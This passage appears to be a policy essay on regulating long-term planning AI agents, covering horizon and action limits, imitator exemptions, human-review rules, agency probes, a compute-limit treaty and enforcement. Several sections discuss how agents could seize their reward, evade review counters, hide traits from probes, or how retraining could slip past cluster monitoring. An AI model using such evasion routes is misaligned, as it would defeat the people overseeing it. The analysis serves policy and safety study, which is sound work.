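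The definition doesn't specify how long a long horizon is, which matters most commercially for coding agents. A one-month limit would exempt an agent trained on day-long attempts, while a one-hour limit would prohibit that training. The right limit depends on how quickly an agent could take control of its reward or stop the clock, which nobody knows. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raises the same difficulty about agents that plan only within a fixed time. It also cites work by David Krueger and co-authors in which rewarding only immediate results didn't completely remove the incentive for longer-term manipulation.

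Hours may also be the wrong measure. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 36,000 in an hour, more than an office worker might take in weeks. A regulator could limit the number of actions instead, but a developer could then combine many small actions into one large one. A workable rule would probably need to limit both hours and actions, and define an action by its effects outside the computer.

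MONA raises the question of whether the law should apply to the agent alone or to the agent and its overseer together. The agent considers only the approval it will get for its current step, but the two together favor plans that serve a distant goal because the overseer supplies the foresight. A regulator could exempt approval that a person gives before seeing any results, and apply the ban when a developer calculates approval by letting the agent finish the task. If a planning program replaced the person, the combined system would fit the definition again.

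Predictors are harder to regulate because a user can turn one into a long-term planning agent (LTPA) with a few lines of code, even if the seller trained it entirely on human text and reported this truthfully. A rule that covered only training would miss such an agent, so the ban would also have to apply to people who build agents from existing models. Sellers could help by refusing requests to compare plans for a long-term goal, but this would also stop a charity from using the predictor to compare ways of reducing malaria over ten years.

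Pessimistic agents and reward learners fall under the ban even though their designers meant them to have no incentive to tamper. A quantilizer that ranks plans by their long-term results arguably does too. Cohen helped invent the pessimistic agent, and his proposal would ban advanced versions of it until someone could show that a practical one kept its theoretical guarantees. Researchers could still study these designs below the capability limit. But the ban would give companies no immediate reason to prefer a capable reward learner to a capable reward maximizer, since both would be illegal.

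The phrase "designed to" is also an imperfect test of which systems are dangerous. Alex Turner argues that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. If he is right, the ban would stop some harmless systems. It would also miss an imitator that secretly developed a long-term goal, because nobody designed the imitator to have one. Regulators can still judge a system's design more easily than its motives, because they can read the training code but can't yet read a neural network's goals.

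### Harmless systems and the exemption for imitators

Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some agents that would never have tried to escape. He told the Center for AI Policy that better research could reduce this loss, but that he wasn't optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary and didn't think society could safely wait for one.

The loss of capability could be large if regulators set the limit on training computation cautiously. Suppose their best guess is that a dangerous agent takes 10²⁸ operations to train, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. To keep the chance of missing a dangerous agent to 1%, they would have to set the limit at about 3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate of training computation is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 ×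 10²⁵ operations. A long-term planning agent (LTPA) built from this 2024 model would be more than ten times over the limit.

An exemption for imitators would reduce the loss considerably. With one, a company could train an imitator far above the limit and sell it for customer service, translation or routine programming. Cohen would "give a pass" to pure human imitations because he expects them to act like people however capable they become. Cohen and Hutter distinguish algorithms that may pose an extinction risk from those that don't.

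The exemption depends on the safety case for imitators, which has critics, and it raises practical problems. A model trained on an RL agent's outputs is technically an imitator, but it doesn't imitate people. The exemption should therefore require data from people, and regulators would have to check where the data came from, which is difficult now that so much public text comes from AI.

A powerful imitator is also one of the main resources for building an LTPA. A developer who has one can add long-horizon RL for much less than it cost to train the model from scratch. If the law controls the resources for building LTPAs, it may have to control the imitator's weights, even though it allows the imitator itself. A company could keep its exemption by protecting the weights from theft and reporting any further training. Publishing the weights would let anyone add the RL, so open release may be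 incompatible with the exemption for highly capable imitators.

Researchers who study open models would object to this, as some did to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Cohen considered their concern for open models legitimate but thought they underestimated how much harm some of those models could cause. He compared them to virologists who value risky experiments because they see the scientific benefits more clearly than the possible harm. The comparison is fair for a model that someone has good reason to think dangerous, but less persuasive for one that a regulator includes only because the limit has a wide safety margin.

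### Limiting autonomous operation

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate how long an agent can act on its own instead of how its developer trained it. He argues that limits on training computation miss agents that get their abilities by reasoning longer at run time. Limiting computation at run time is difficult because several agents may share the work, or store results and reuse them later. An agent may also retrain itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

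His simplest rule concerns sequences of actions. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row. They must then stop or consult a person. Developers would submit three things to a regulator:

- a description of the actions the agent may take by itself
- the longest sequence it may take before a person intervenes, and how they count its length
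- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, from past use and tests

Only actions with outside effects, such as using another company's software, need to count toward the limit, so an agent could reason privately for any length of time.

A rule that makes a system stop for human review after a set number of actions covers a predictor run in a loop as well as an RL agent, and a regulator can apply it without defining a long horizon. Its capability cost is also easy to estimate. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and must stop every 100, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each stop works more than eight hours a day for that one agent. Stopping every 1,000 actions reduces this to 50 minutes.

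The weakest part of Osogami's rule is the evidence from testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one sequence of actions in a million causes a catastrophe, a developer needs about 3 million independent trials without a catastrophe. If seizing control takes at least 1,000 actions, sequences of 999 will look harmless no matter how many the developer tests. Osogami presents the rule as a starting point for research and admits that he has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone planning it.

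Limiting how many actions an agent can take between reviews doesn't shorten its optimization horizon. An agent trained to maximize reward over 10,000 actions can use its first 100 to prepare for the next 100, provided that the reviewer doesn't notice. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions, with the limit written into its objective, but the agent has a reason to miscount, so an external counter that it can't reach would be safer. The limit therefore works best with a design that gives the agent little to gain from evading it.

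### Measuring agency inside the model

A regulator could instead examine the finished system for signs that it pursues goals by itself. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggested setting a threshold of agency, above which a system could be kept out of fields such as energy, finance, health care and the military. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a way to measure it, using three traits:

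- preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation: how far it proceeds without asking for guidance
- goal persistence: how it adapts to obstacles while continuing to pursue the same goal

The proposal is to train probes, simple formulas that estimate each trait from the numbers inside a running model. Adding a suitable vector to those numbers might then strengthen or weaken the trait. With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and prohibit systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency, which would give companies a financial reason to reduce it.

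The probes Boddy and Joseph propose could catch a long-term planner that arose by accident, which a ban based on design would miss, but they haven't tested whether the probes work. None of their three traits measures how far ahead a system plans, so an agent that persists at an hour-long task might score the same as one with a ten-year plan. They also suggest high goal persistence for agents in critical infrastructure, to make them reliable, but such an agent might treat a person trying to stop it as an obstacle. If companies trained models to score low on a trait, the models might keep it in a form the probes didn't detect.

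### Prohibition until proven safe

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a version of the ban to governments before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* called on them to prohibit LTPAs until developers knew how to make them understandable, transparent and fully controllable. It also called on governments to regulate all models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and to ban their open release.

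CFG's definition differs from that of Cohen and co-authors. It covers systems that can carry out complex, multi-step strategies based on rewards from people and on internal goals that their creators can't see. A developer can tell from its own code whether training rewarded long-term results, but nobody can yet show that a large neural network has no hidden goals. CFG's definition could therefore cover nearly every capable agent if developers must prove that their systems have no such goals, or hardly any if someone else must prove that they do. The demand for proof of safety suggests that CFG would put the burden on developers.

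That burden is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, but "fully controllable" is a very high standard. A developer might be able to prove, under certain assumptions, that a pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events with 99% probability, but the agent would still fail CFG's test. A regulator that wanted companies to invest in safer designs would need to state what evidence it would accept, because companies would otherwise have little reason to produce any.

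In 2023, a group of experts that included Russell proposed more flexible powers. Common Dreams reported that they wanted governments to be ready to license the development of systems that could evade human control, and to pause that development in response to worrying capabilities. Regulators would not need a fixed definition, but they would have to recognize the danger in time.

### Halting advanced AI whatever its design

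Other proposals would restrict LTPAs and imitators alike. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

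These limits count RL and imitation learning together, so they would prohibit an imitator as large as Llama 3.1 as well as any agent built from it. But they would give inspectors something physical to look for, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which governments can trace from the factory. The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

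The limit on small clusters protects better against training a new model than against retraining an existing one. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed can perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but less than five months to reach 10²³. Someone with a powerful existing model could therefore exceed the treaty's limit on further training, possibly by adding long-horizon RL, without using a cluster large enough to require monitoring.

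Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years. They acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give governments powers they could abuse, but argue that without it, whoever built superintelligence might gain far more power. They also admit that the treaty doesn't yet have political support, and suggest introducing it in stages.

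In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sets out another plan for a slowdown led by the United States and China. Like the treaty, his plan treats loss of control as one of several dangers, along with the concentration of power. This is an argument for a halt broader than a ban on LTPAs, which would not stop a small group from seizing power with the help of an imitator that has no reason to tamper.

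### Where existing laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then meet extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including autonomy. The Act has no criterion for how long after an action a reward may arrive during training, so the same presumption applies to two models trained with the same amount of computation, even if only one is an LTPA.

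President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Cohen had said that the bill was hardly about loss of control, since it mainly addressed cyberattacks, weapons and other harms smaller than extinction. A 2025 California law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law mentions RL only to include it in that total.

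Computation is a convenient measure because companies already record it and can estimate it before training begins. It works less well for long-term planning agents, because a relatively small amount of RL could turn an imitator into one. A law could address this by requiring companies already over the computation threshold to report their longest training horizon and the source of each reward. This would add very little work for companies, and regulators could see how many systems a ban might affect.

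METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), addressed to the White House's science office, asked the US government to help create formal standards for measuring how well AI works autonomously over long periods, and to consider requiring reports on large training runs. A regulator applying the proposal of Cohen and co-authors needs to know both what an agent can do and how far ahead it plans, and such standards would measure only what it can do.

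### How capability cost affects enforcement

A company has a financial reason to obey a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the profit from breaking it. With a 20% chance of detection and a $500 million fine, the expected penalty is $100 million. That is enough if the compliant design reduces profit by $50 million. If it reduces profit by $2 billion, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, or the regulator would need another penalty, such as ordering the company to delete the model.

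A rule restricting long-horizon reinforcement learning is easy to enforce if it reduces capability only slightly. Some companies might even use the restricted design without a rule, particularly for work in which hidden faults are expensive, but a rule would still help by binding the companies that wouldn't. A rule against training on year-long outcomes would probably reduce capability only slightly today, though it wouldn't affect coding agents.

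If the design makes AI much less capable, a rule is more necessary, since any company that adopted the design alone would fall behind its competitors. But evading the rule would also be more profitable, especially abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At the current rate of progress, a US rule that cut the length of tasks its agents can finish to a third would use up about the same lead. A rule that reduced capability further would probably need an international agreement to survive politically.

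The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in its proposals on AI that automates AI research that near-term policies should avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A national ban on long-term planning agents protects a cautious company from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Export controls on chips could reduce the foreign advantage, though they become less effective as algorithms need fewer chips.

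A ban based on training horizons would also be harder to verify across borders than a limit on computation. Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal a data center, but not how its operator assigns rewards. Even distinguishing RL training from ordinary use is difficult, because much of the training consists of the model attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Inspectors would need to see the training code and check that the operator actually ran it. Companies and governments would resist showing their most valuable methods to foreign inspectors.

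If the capability cost grows over time, the best time to adopt a rule is while that cost is still small. An agent limited to tasks that take a person a week loses little today, but at the current rate unrestricted agents would finish tasks 100 times as long in two years. An early rule would not force companies to withdraw popular products that customers had built businesses around. Scher and colleagues add that if governments wait, chips will spread and secret facilities may appear.

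An early horizon limit would sacrifice the least capability, but lawmakers would also know the least about where to set it, which is a serious drawback. A limit that turned out to be far too strict would sacrifice useful agents for no gain in safety, while one that was too generous might give people false confidence. As AI capabilities grew, the limit would sacrifice more, and pressure to repeal it would increase each year. A country that passes a limit would therefore need to build its inspection system and negotiate with other countries while compliance still means giving up little capability.

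Governments could also use a limit on computation to make restricted designs more competitive. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lists approved techniques for monitored training runs. A more permissive version could let companies exceed the ordinary limit if they used only imitation and human approval, and let inspectors confirm it. A restricted agent trained with ten times the computation might then outperform unrestricted agents kept below the limit, even if its design is less capable at equal computation. The extra computation would help an imitator less than other designs, though.
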